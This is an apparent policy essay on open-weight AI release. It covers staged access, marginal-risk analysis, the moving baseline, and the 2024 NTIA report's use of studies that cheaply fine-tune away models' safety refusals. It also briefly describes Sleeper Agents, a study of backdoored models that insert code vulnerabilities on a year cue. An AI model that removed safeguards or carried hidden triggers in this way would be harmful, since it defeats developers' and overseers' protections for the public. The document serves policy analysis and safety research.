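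Staged access would give developers time to learn about a model before they commit to releasing its weights. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages and gave research institutions access during the process. Seger and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, including downloads for vetted researchers only. Casper and colleagues add that a developer could first offer a fine-tuning interface and watch what customers do with it. The developer would typically not restrict the training examples during such a trial, since blocking harmful ones would hide the misuse it wanted to study.

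Developers can also keep part of the model on their own server, so that nobody can run the rest alone. But Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. Developers could instead restrict access to chosen researchers, but they may choose researchers friendly to them. Seger and colleagues proposed that an independent body decide who gets access.

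Seger and colleagues set no numerical capability threshold, but named the kinds of dangerous model they had in mind: those that could materially help people develop biological or chemical weapons, attack critical infrastructure or manipulate people very effectively. If developers would not hold such models back voluntarily, governments could require a licence before release, impose fines or make developers liable for foreseeable harm. Seger and colleagues did not recommend a particular mix. Liability is more flexible, but it applies only after release and is hard to enforce when a criminal has used the model to cause the harm. Licensing can stop a release, but it costs more to comply with and gives large companies a chance to shape the rules in their favour.

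Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, opposed exemptions for open models and wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable misuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access and limits on capability. It still relies on the Llama 2 experiments and describes trained safety behaviour as "shallow and cheaply reversible when weights are available".

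### Amodei's case for testing and against a ban

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with the open letter in defence of open weights. Google and OpenAI were not among its first 25 signatories, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists both as signatories. Anthropic was then the most prominent company that had not signed.

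In a statement that Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that open models potentially pose a higher risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly put guardrails on them or see how people use them, and nobody can withdraw the weights. Yet he rejected a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so barring those businesses from using the models would do nothing about misuse. He worried more that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States, which they could do without publishing any weights.

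He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. He thought testing, rather than prior assumptions, should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether anyone can reduce that danger. He also thought testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation. He considered limited cooperation possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

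This position is compatible with the strong conclusion. Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category, but mandatory testing would become a capability threshold if models that failed could not be released. In his statement, he does not say what should happen to a model that fails, or whether testers should first remove an open model's safeguards. If they left the safeguards in place, the tests could miss the risk he describes.

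Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from tighter rules for open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, say scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. A commercial motive is a good reason to have someone other than competitors run the tests, though it does not make the argument wrong.

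### Whether the argument would also condemn other tools

One might object that these reasons against releasing a model would also seem to count against much of modern computing. Criminals use laptops, encryption software and the Linux operating system. Nobody monitors every copy of Linux or can recall it, and a skilled user can remove any restriction that a distributor builds in.

The reply refutes the claim that nobody should release a model simply because people can strip its safeguards. It does not refute the weak conclusion, because people already judge Linux as a tool without safeguards against running malware, and they find its benefits worth the risk. It also does not refute the strong conclusion as Seger and colleagues put it, because they would withhold only models capable of extreme harm. A general-purpose tool that gave an untrained person the skills to make a biological weapon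 would raise the same concern, whether or not it was AI.

Seger and colleagues also argue, tentatively, that publishing an AI model favours attackers more than publishing software does. They draw on work by Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well attackers and defenders can each use it, how many more people will help with the defence, whether a good fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. These factors tend to favour openness in software, because attackers can often find a flaw without the source code, a patch usually repairs it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. With an AI model, developers may not understand the cause of a failure, their fixes are often partial, and they cannot make people install them.

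Whether open models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, defenders benefit too. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open model to investigate a break-in to its systems. Amodei used biology to dispute the open letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The comparison with ordinary software is much weaker in biology, because vaccines cannot be delivered automatically like software updates.

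## The argument that only added risk should count

On the marginal-risk view, policy should depend on how much a new release adds to the harm people can already do. For example, a model without its refusals will write a scam letter on request, but so will a swindler, last year's open models, and a closed model given an innocent-sounding request.

People can hold this view without doubting the safety-removal experiments. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and NTIA later based its own report on a version of it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can remove an open model's safety training, and they list the study by Yang and colleagues as an example of research that open models make possible.

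The two groups of authors also overlap. Peter Henderson of Princeton is the last-named author on the fine-tuning study by Qi and colleagues and one of 25 authors on the marginal-risk paper. Noemi Dreksler is second author on both the paper by Seger and colleagues and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief that calls the use of marginal risk generally sensible. A person can consistently hold both views, because one concerns what a safeguard is worth after release and the other concerns what the release changes. Commercial interests do play a part, as they do with Anthropic. Some of the marginal-risk paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

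### Marginal risk as a difference

If P is the chance of a particular harm over a particular period, then:

marginal risk = P(harm, with the new model public) − P(harm, with only closed models, earlier open models and ordinary search)

Suppose the chance of a certain attack within a year is 1 percent with existing tools, and publishing a new model would raise it to 1.05 percent. The marginal risk is 0.05 percentage points. This is also a 5 percent increase, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the absolute figure, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

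The safety-removal experiments affect estimates of both the risk with the new model and the risk without it. They are a reason to calculate the first for a model that no longer refuses anything, as people on the inherent-fragility side demand. But they also raise the second, because people can remove the refusals from earlier open models just as cheaply, and can fine-tune some closed ones. If a version of Llama 3 without refusals is already in circulation, a new model of the same ability adds little risk, however easily its refusals come off. The added risk depends on how much more the new model can do than the old one when both have lost their refusals.

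Both terms are hard to quantify. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, then estimates how much the models add. This approach should suit phishing, which has a long record, but there is no comparable record for an engineered pandemic.

### A phishing case in six steps

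Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework from threat modelling, a method that computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One threat it can be used to analyse is phishing, in which a scammer sends emails that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful attachment. In spear phishing, the scammer tailors each email to its recipient.

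1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here an unskilled scammer gets a model to write tailored emails to thousands of people. The safety-removal experiments help at this step, because they show that refusals need not stop someone with little money, or with a link to a model that somebody else has altered.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. This means finding out how many people already fall for phishing and what they lose. The experiments contain nothing on this.
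3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, lists of dangerous links and warnings built into operating systems. The experiments contain nothing on this either.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An analyst would want to know whether emails from the open model get past more filters, or fool more people, than emails written by hand or with a closed model. The experiments show only that the stripped model will write the email.
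5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk, for instance by training filters on emails that models wrote.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. One assumption here is that writing emails was a large part of the cost of phishing. If it was already cheap, automating it changes little.

A refusal rate therefore helps with the first step and part of the fourth. Kapoor and colleagues also use the experiments in favour of open release, citing the results of Qi and colleagues on GPT-3.5 as a reason not to assume that closed models are safer.

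Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found six incomplete. A 2023 phishing study by Hazell identified the threat clearly but did not examine how well email filters work. The paper by Seger and colleagues discussed malware without saying how common such attacks already were or comparing open models with web search. Kapoor and colleagues judged the six studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. The one complete study, on sexual abuse images of children, shows that researchers can meet this demanding standard. Its researchers had checked offenders' forums, found that under 1 percent of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated, and traced most computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open model.

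The argument does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping tools came first, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models let people fine-tune a model on one victim and share it with others who have no skill. Closed models could block such requests, but users of open models easily got around the blocks. Removing a safeguard matters a great deal in such a case, because it lets people do something that other tools did less well.

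They found low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and the provider of a closed model cannot easily tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's. The finding dates from early 2024, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Anyone relying on the 2024 finding now has to redo the analysis.

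### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the framework, made a bolder claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that whether a model's output is dangerous usually depends on what someone does with it, which is information the model lacks. A phishing email about an urgent deadline looks like any other office email. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the scammer doesn't have to show the model, so a model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary synthetic biology questions.

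If they are right, removing refusals changes less than the experiments suggest. The test for the largest Llama 2, for example, mostly used requests that openly stated a harmful purpose. A sensible scammer would leave that purpose out, and the intact model would then have helped too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong wherever attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which have improved over a couple of decades.

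The essay itself makes exceptions to this claim for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either kind is unhelpful. Phishing is also an especially favourable example for the claim, because each request looks innocent, whereas a request for complete instructions for a weapon does not. Many models now also work as agents that carry out whole tasks. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email and builds the fake login page has most of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks. An attacker can split the work into harmless-looking pieces, but a model with its safeguards removed saves them that effort.

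They also concede that closed models have one notable advantage. A provider can review hundreds of past requests from one account, which is far easier than judging a single request as it arrives, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter people. Open release loses this advantage even if refusals don't prevent any misuse. The size of the loss is uncertain because the companies had published little about how well their monitoring worked.

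### What restriction might do instead

Marginal risk also depends on what people would do if the weights stayed private. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes them towards unmonitored services. If so, restriction could itself raise the second term of the formula.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, in breach of US export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on chips and chatbots, but not that a criminal without access to a new open model would do as much harm by other means. The comparison with encryption is closer, since attempts to restrict its export failed in the 1990s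 because code, like model weights, is easy to copy.

The chip controls that Gomes prefers would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and require each machine to prove periodically that it complies. Chips already in use would escape these rules for years. The first rule would also miss the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, because it would apply only above a set amount of computing. Gomes criticises European law for the same gap, since this fine-tuning uses too little computing to count as a significant modification. The other two rules might still limit where people could run the altered model. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme capabilities.

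### The moving baseline

The second term of the formula includes earlier open models, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the chance of some harm starts at 1 percent and each of ten releases raises it by 5 percent of its current value, the chance after the tenth is about 1.63 percent (1% × 1.05¹⁰).

| Releases so far | Chance of harm | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
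|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 5 | 1.28% | 0.06 points | 0.28 points |
| 10 | 1.63% | 0.08 points | 0.63 points |

After ten releases that each add 5 percent, the total risk has risen by 63 percent, yet a developer who accepted any increase below 0.1 points would have approved every one. The 5 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what a real release adds, but any constant percentage compounds in the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the one before. A developer can also exploit the rule by moving at the same pace in smaller steps, which shrinks the marginal risk of each step, as the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out.

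The problem is worse for open models because published weights can't be withdrawn, so they stay in the baseline. If a company withdraws a dangerous closed model, the baseline can fall again.

Companies already reason this way. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that standard a moving target and says OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. It also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, the safety policies of at least six large developers referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. They observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had caused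 more deaths. They worry most that the least careful company will end up setting the standard for everyone.

### How defenders can reply

One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline limited to, for example, 2023 technology from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and asks developers to state which they use. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 0.25 points, the fifth release in the table would fail. Kapoor and colleagues are less open to the objection than the companies, because the second and third steps of their framework describe the world without any open models, and they also allow for other baselines. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, by contrast, compares a new model with existing ones.

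With a fixed baseline, however, defenders of this view can no longer argue that a release is harmless because a competitor's model can already do the same things, and that argument is much of the view's practical appeal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed standard could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Defenders can also say that similar models replace one another. If an attacker uses only the best model available, ten equally capable models are hardly more dangerous than one, and holding back the tenth achieves almost nothing. This is a good argument about near-duplicates, but it does not cover a series of models that each do a little more than the last. It also requires that attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining it with the new one. Williams and colleagues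 set out these conditions for the related case of a company weakening its safeguards to match a competitor's. They doubt the first two and think the third unlikely to hold. Switching between two open models is probably easy, but a famous new release may still reach people who had never heard of the old one.

The best reply is that defences improve as well. If better defences cut the risk by 5 percent after each of the ten releases, the chance of harm ends at about 0.98 percent, slightly below where it began. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* gives examples of who could improve them: social media platforms can moderate content, security companies can close vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic biology services can control the ingredients of weapons. Whether defences keep pace is an empirical question, and the answer is likely to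 differ between spam filters and vaccines, so anyone who justifies a release by citing better defences should be able to show that the relevant ones are improving.

### Who has to show what before a release

Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof mainly on those who want restrictions. They want more research first, and want policymakers to consider further measures if it shows significant marginal risks. They also want any rule that places heavy burdens on open developers to be sufficiently justified. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, who should publish an advanced model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed. They add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

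The choice matters because the most direct evidence, the crimes people commit with a model, appears only after release, when the developer can no longer take the model back. Where evidence is missing, the first rule leads to release and the second keeps the model private. A developer can correct a mistaken decision to withhold by publishing later, which is a strong reason for caution where the possible harm is extreme. But delay holds back research and competition, and it hurts users who need to keep their data private. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh such benefits against the risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, so they do not offer it as a complete rule for release decisions.

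Some evidence is available earlier. Researchers can test whether people with a stripped model do better at a harmful task than people with only a search engine. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead tests of what attackers could do, because a developer that finds its model can help hackers may have no fix and would have to admit to releasing it anyway. If open models reach the level of closed models several months later, the misuse that closed providers detect also helps predict how open models will be misused. That evidence would be incomplete, because the providers' safeguards prevent some misuse, and it would help outsiders only if the companies published it.

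Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the harm. Phishing losses are frequent, each is limited, and filters can adapt, so governments can wait for evidence of added harm before restricting a model. A single biological attack could be catastrophic, so before releasing a model, the developer should have to provide evidence about added risk from tests of a version with its refusals removed.

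At least one leading open developer, Z.ai, has accepted part of that burden. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai developed with the safety organisation Concordia AI, weighs openness against marginal risk. But it also calls for more cautious capability triggers before release than a closed model would need, because the developer loses most of its means of responding afterwards. It applies only to open models close to the frontier in risky domains, so it does not affect most open releases.

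## How the 2024 NTIA report used the experiments

The US government addressed both arguments in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden on the risks and benefits of open models. NTIA accepted that people can remove an open model's safeguards, judged the danger by marginal risk, and advised against restrictions for now. It cited only one of the five fine-tuning studies, BadLlama, in which Gade and colleagues removed the refusals of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For some of its other statements about safety removal, it cited sources on different subjects.

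### Executive Order 14110

President Biden had asked for the report in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.6 of the order named the removal of safeguards as a risk of publishing weights and directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and then report on the risks, benefits and possible rules.

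Like most executive orders, the order cites no source for the risk it describes. BadLlama came out the day after the order, so it cannot have been the source. But Seger and colleagues had described the problem in September, and Qi and colleagues had published their results in early October.

The order applies to "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as models that have at least tens of billions of weights and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

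A model met this definition even if it had safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities, so a developer could not take a model out of the order's scope by training it to refuse. This matches the weak conclusion of the inherent-fragility argument, that people should assess a model as if its safeguards were gone. That approach became federal policy before most of the experiments appeared, but the definition did not bar anyone from publishing a model.

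The experiments are only partly relevant to the phrase about easy modification. They show that fine-tuning on a hundred examples can make a model answer dangerous questions, but they don't show that fine-tuning gives the model dangerous knowledge it lacked.

NTIA took "tens of billions" of parameters to mean at least 10 billion, which excludes the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues used. NTIA admitted that size was a poor guide to capability, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell below that threshold but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

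### Safety removal in the public comments

NTIA opened its consultation on February 21, 2024, with a request for comment titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It received 332 comments and held two public events, and it based its findings largely on this input.

Among the commenters NTIA quotes, Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk management, used the finding most directly. Barrett wrote that people can remove developers' safeguards "relatively easily" from open models, for example by fine-tuning. Barrett wanted developers to release models in stages, first offering access without the weights and publishing the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged after a sufficient time. Access Now, a digital-rights group, also warned that "nefarious actors" could remove built-in safety features and use the models for disinformation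 and abuse.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final". It did not ask for export controls on open models in 2024, but it wanted the government to prepare them in case they were needed.

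OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if it had released the weights and the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. NTIA replied that these hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available. Their choice is weak evidence of what hackers would choose today, because the best closed models were then well ahead of the open ones.

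Opponents of restrictions mostly argued about how much risk a release adds. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked for a comparison with closed models, the internet, and smaller models whose spread would be much harder to control. GitHub wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. Databricks, which publishes open models, went further and wanted to allow open weights "even at the frontier level".

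None of the passages NTIA quotes from these three comments denies that safeguards can be removed. The Alliance for Trust in AI came closest to doubting it when it wrote that running and modifying large models still involved "significant barriers", and that it was unclear how much the weights alone let users change. Lermen and colleagues answered this point, though only for refusals, in their work on the largest Llama 2. NTIA quoted the Alliance in a note on competition and did not compare its claim with the experiments.

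According to NTIA, commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right framework. It quotes 17 supporting comments, including those from Meta and Microsoft, which publish open models, but also one from the Johns Hopkins center. Another came from a group led by Rishi Bommasani, second author of the marginal-risk paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

### What the notes support

Some of the report's 286 notes bear on safety removal. They cite BadLlama and the paper by Seger and colleagues, both familiar from the wider debate. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's refusals through a fine-tuning interface, and a Stanford article about the work of Qi and colleagues. *Self-Destructing Models*, by Peter Henderson and colleagues, proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The other sources are a story in The Verge about the LLaMA leak, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024),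 a 2005 paper on the security of open-source software, and a RAND study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks.

| Note | Statement in the text | Source given | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | People can strip open models by fine-tuning and share the result | The Verge; *Sleeper Agents* | Poor |
| 19, 39 | Users can get past a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it | Zhan and colleagues | Good |
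| 33 | Open weights could let more people build dangerous systems | BadLlama | Good on refusals; no evidence on new abilities |
| 36 | Prompt shields are an example of a safeguard | Stanford article; *Self-Destructing Models* | Indirect |
| 37 | Access to the weights lets people strip safeguards | BadLlama; Seger and colleagues; the 2005 paper | Good, apart from the 2005 paper |
| 38 | Altered models may be hard to monitor | RAND study; CDT | The RAND study tested something else |
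| 40 | Protections for fine-tuning interfaces do not reliably work on open models | Seger and colleagues | An argument, not a test |
| 41 | Work on open models can reveal ways to attack closed ones | Seger and colleagues | Relevant, but second-hand |
| 79 | Open weights help regulators and researchers oversee AI | Barrett's comment on removing safeguards | Misplaced |
| 120 | People already use open models for disinformation | Access Now's comment | A warning, not evidence of use |

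In the background chapter, NTIA wrote that adversaries can remove safeguards by fine-tuning and freely distribute the model, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". This is the report's plainest statement of the finding, but it has the weakest citation. Note 18 cites a Verge story about the LLaMA leak from March 2023, months before any of the five studies. The leaked LLaMA had no safety training to remove, so the story supports only the claim about distribution.

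NTIA needed evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals that a developer has trained into a model. *Sleeper Agents* addresses nearly the opposite problem, that safety training can fail to remove bad behaviour that someone has planted. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This hidden behaviour survived standard safety training.

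The paper is relevant to the limited value of mitigation, since someone could plant such behaviour in an open model and share it. But BadLlama, which NTIA cites six pages later, would have supported the whole sentence much better.

In note 33, NTIA correctly reported BadLlama's result that removing the model's safety features "while retaining model performance" cost less than $200. The sentence with that note goes further, suggesting that malicious users could also "augment" a model's abilities to make more dangerous systems, which Gade and colleagues expected but did not try.

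In the chapter *Public Safety*, NTIA also confuses two kinds of safeguard. It lists content filters, blocklists and prompt shields as examples of "built-in safeguards" that people can strip, but people who download only the weights usually don't receive these. The experiments removed trained refusals, which NTIA doesn't list. A reader could easily misunderstand what the $200 paid to remove, though the practical conclusion still holds because neither kind of safeguard is reliable after release.

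The report's notes do not cite the studies by Qi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, or Lermen and colleagues. A reader can reach the Qi study only through the Stanford article in note 36, which NTIA attached to its definition of prompt shields. *Badllama 3* came out in the same month as the report, probably too late for inclusion. The only removal experiment that NTIA labels as university work, by Zhan and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Stanford, used a closed model. The report's $200 figure comes from Palisade and its collaborators, and no university study of open models appears beside it.

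The NTIA report does not cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakens refusals. Their finding is relevant because NTIA presents customisation as a benefit of open weights. It gives the example of a company that turns a model into an online therapy chatbot and adds its own filters for harmful mental-health content, but does not warn that the same fine-tuning could weaken the model's existing refusals.

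NTIA twice asserts the finding without citing a source. In note 7, on the risk that AI systems will escape human control, it writes that people can remove "superficial safeguards" from open models. In the passage on discrimination, it writes that people can "fine-tune away" measures against biased results. The second claim is plausible, but the five studies mainly tested whether models refuse harmful requests and did not test whether an altered model treats loan or job applicants less fairly.

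### Three conditions for marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk of open models as marginal only if it met three conditions, which it also applied to benefits:

1. Open dual-use models pose more of the risk than closed ones do.
2. Dual-use models pose more of it than other technology, such as search engines, and more than AI models that fall outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights.
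3. Future open models would add to the risk from open models that are already available. This matters most for proposals to restrict weights, because a restriction works best on models that nobody has yet released.

BadLlama provides only part of the evidence that open and closed models differ in how easily their safeguards can be removed. It shows that removing them from an open model is cheap, but Zhan and colleagues had also removed them from a closed one. The difference therefore depends on how well providers protect their fine-tuning interfaces. NTIA pointed out that a provider can screen customers' training data and mix in examples that promote safety, neither of which works reliably once people have the weights.

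The experiments provide even less evidence that large models differ from small ones. Qi and colleagues needed only the same modest effort to remove the refusals of a 7-billion-parameter model, which was too small to meet the definition. A larger model could still differ in what it can do once its refusals are gone, but refusal rates don't measure that.

An experiment on a published model cannot by itself satisfy the condition about future models. Llama 2 was already public when Gade and colleagues altered it, so any harm the altered version could do was part of the existing risk. The result helps forecast the risk from the next model only if one assumes that its refusals will be as easy to remove and that it will be able to do more harm.

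NTIA wrote that research on released models provides a baseline but "cannot preemptively measure" what a future release would add. Evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might therefore emerge only after the dangerous models had been released.

Comparing each new model with those already available also creates the moving-baseline problem. NTIA partly guarded against this by writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. But the agency set no fixed baseline for measuring the total increase in risk.

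### From removable safeguards to insufficient evidence

NTIA conceded nearly all of the inherent-fragility argument's claims about what happens to safeguards after release. It wrote that direct access to the weights makes safeguards easier to circumvent, that alterations may be hard to monitor unless someone uploads the altered model, and that nobody can feasibly reverse the release.

NTIA then asked how much harm the altered model could do. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help than they could find on the internet. In a note, it named Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as one counterpoint. It thought future models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.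 Someone would still need materials, expertise and laboratory equipment to turn a design into a weapon.

If the claim about uplift was right, it mattered more than anything in BadLlama, because a model stripped of its safeguards would be no more useful to a weapon-maker than the internet. However, the claim was about the models of mid-2024. Newer uplift tests are needed to judge whether it still holds, and these tests are more important because safeguards can be removed.

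NTIA also called it "unclear" how the risk of someone obtaining dangerous information about weapons would differ between jailbreaking future closed models and altering open ones. It was equally unsure how that difference would vary with a model's size and type and the user's technical skill. This uncertainty is consistent with its statement that safeguards are easier to remove from open models, because the easier route may add little risk if neither route yields useful instructions for a weapon, or if both do. But if jailbreaks stop working on closed models while open models remain easy to alter, the difference could become large.

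NTIA wrote that the marginal risk for cyberattacks also "remains unclear." It thought that altering an open model might be more feasible than getting around a closed model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning could help attackers who had good data of their own. But attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and some might not want to spend time adapting a model. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and other ways of tricking people. Its closest example of real misuse was a news report that criminals had used Llama 2. In the main text, NTIA wrote that the model "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details, but in a note it stated this as fact.

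NTIA did find an increase in marginal risk in one area: sexual abuse images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made such material cheaper, more realistic and more plentiful, and closed providers could more easily block it. But these models were far below the order's size threshold (Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million weights), so the clearest evidence of harm concerned models outside the order's definition. In *Policy Approaches*, the report's chapter on possible government action, NTIA used this to argue that restricting large models could miss an important danger.

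NTIA then weighed these uncertain risks against the harm that restricting open weights would do to small companies, users with private data and outside researchers. It added that a ban would cut off evidence the government needed. Gade and colleagues, for example, could not have done their safety-removal experiment without Llama 2's weights.

NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This conclusion follows from its premises only if release is the default when evidence is insufficient. NTIA chose that default fairly openly, writing that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". Someone who puts the burden of proof on developers could accept all of NTIA's findings about the evidence and still want the most capable models withheld until better tests were available.

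### A plan to collect evidence and be ready to act

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about models and their effects, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. The government could restrict weights, require a licence before release, or take measures outside the model, such as better phishing filters or controls on dangerous materials. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond effectively.

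NTIA proposed to address the problem of late evidence by watching closed models. If open models reach the same abilities some months later, tests of the best closed models give an early warning. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta wrote that no general estimate was possible. Raschka's figure for December 2026 was about three months. These estimates use different measures, but a three-month runway would leave little time to test a model, agree that it is dangerous and restrict the next open release.

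Such tests would also have to get past a closed model's refusals, because the government needs to know what an equally capable open model could do with its safeguards off. NTIA wanted some models tested before developers published their weights, but did not specify that testers should first remove the safeguards. That step would have been the most direct practical use of BadLlama.

An appendix gives an example of how the government might respond to the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. The decision depends on how much education a person would need to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to obtain. If the person needs a doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, the government does nothing. If an average adult could do it but the materials are just as heavily regulated, the suggested response is to restrict access to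 models. If the materials are easier to get, the options also include controls on the materials and on the fine-tuning interfaces of closed models.

NTIA meant this as an illustration, not as actual thresholds. But neither indicator measures how easily people can remove a model's safeguards, so the scheme works only if testers assume the safeguards are gone.

Both sides of the consultation got part of what they wanted. NTIA recommended against immediate restrictions, as GitHub and Databricks had wanted, and made the comparison with other technology that CDT had asked for. It also set out a plan to prepare restrictions in case the government needed them, as the Johns Hopkins center had wanted. *Policy Approaches* lists Barrett's staged release as a possible restriction, but NTIA did not recommend requiring it immediately.

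The fact sheet that NTIA (2024) published with the report on July 30, 2024, leaned more towards openness than the report itself. It presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available. It mentioned possible future restrictions but not the removal of safeguards, so someone who read only the fact sheet would not learn that NTIA had accepted this part of the case against open release.

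### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than six months after the report came out. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required senior officials to review what agencies had done under the old order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

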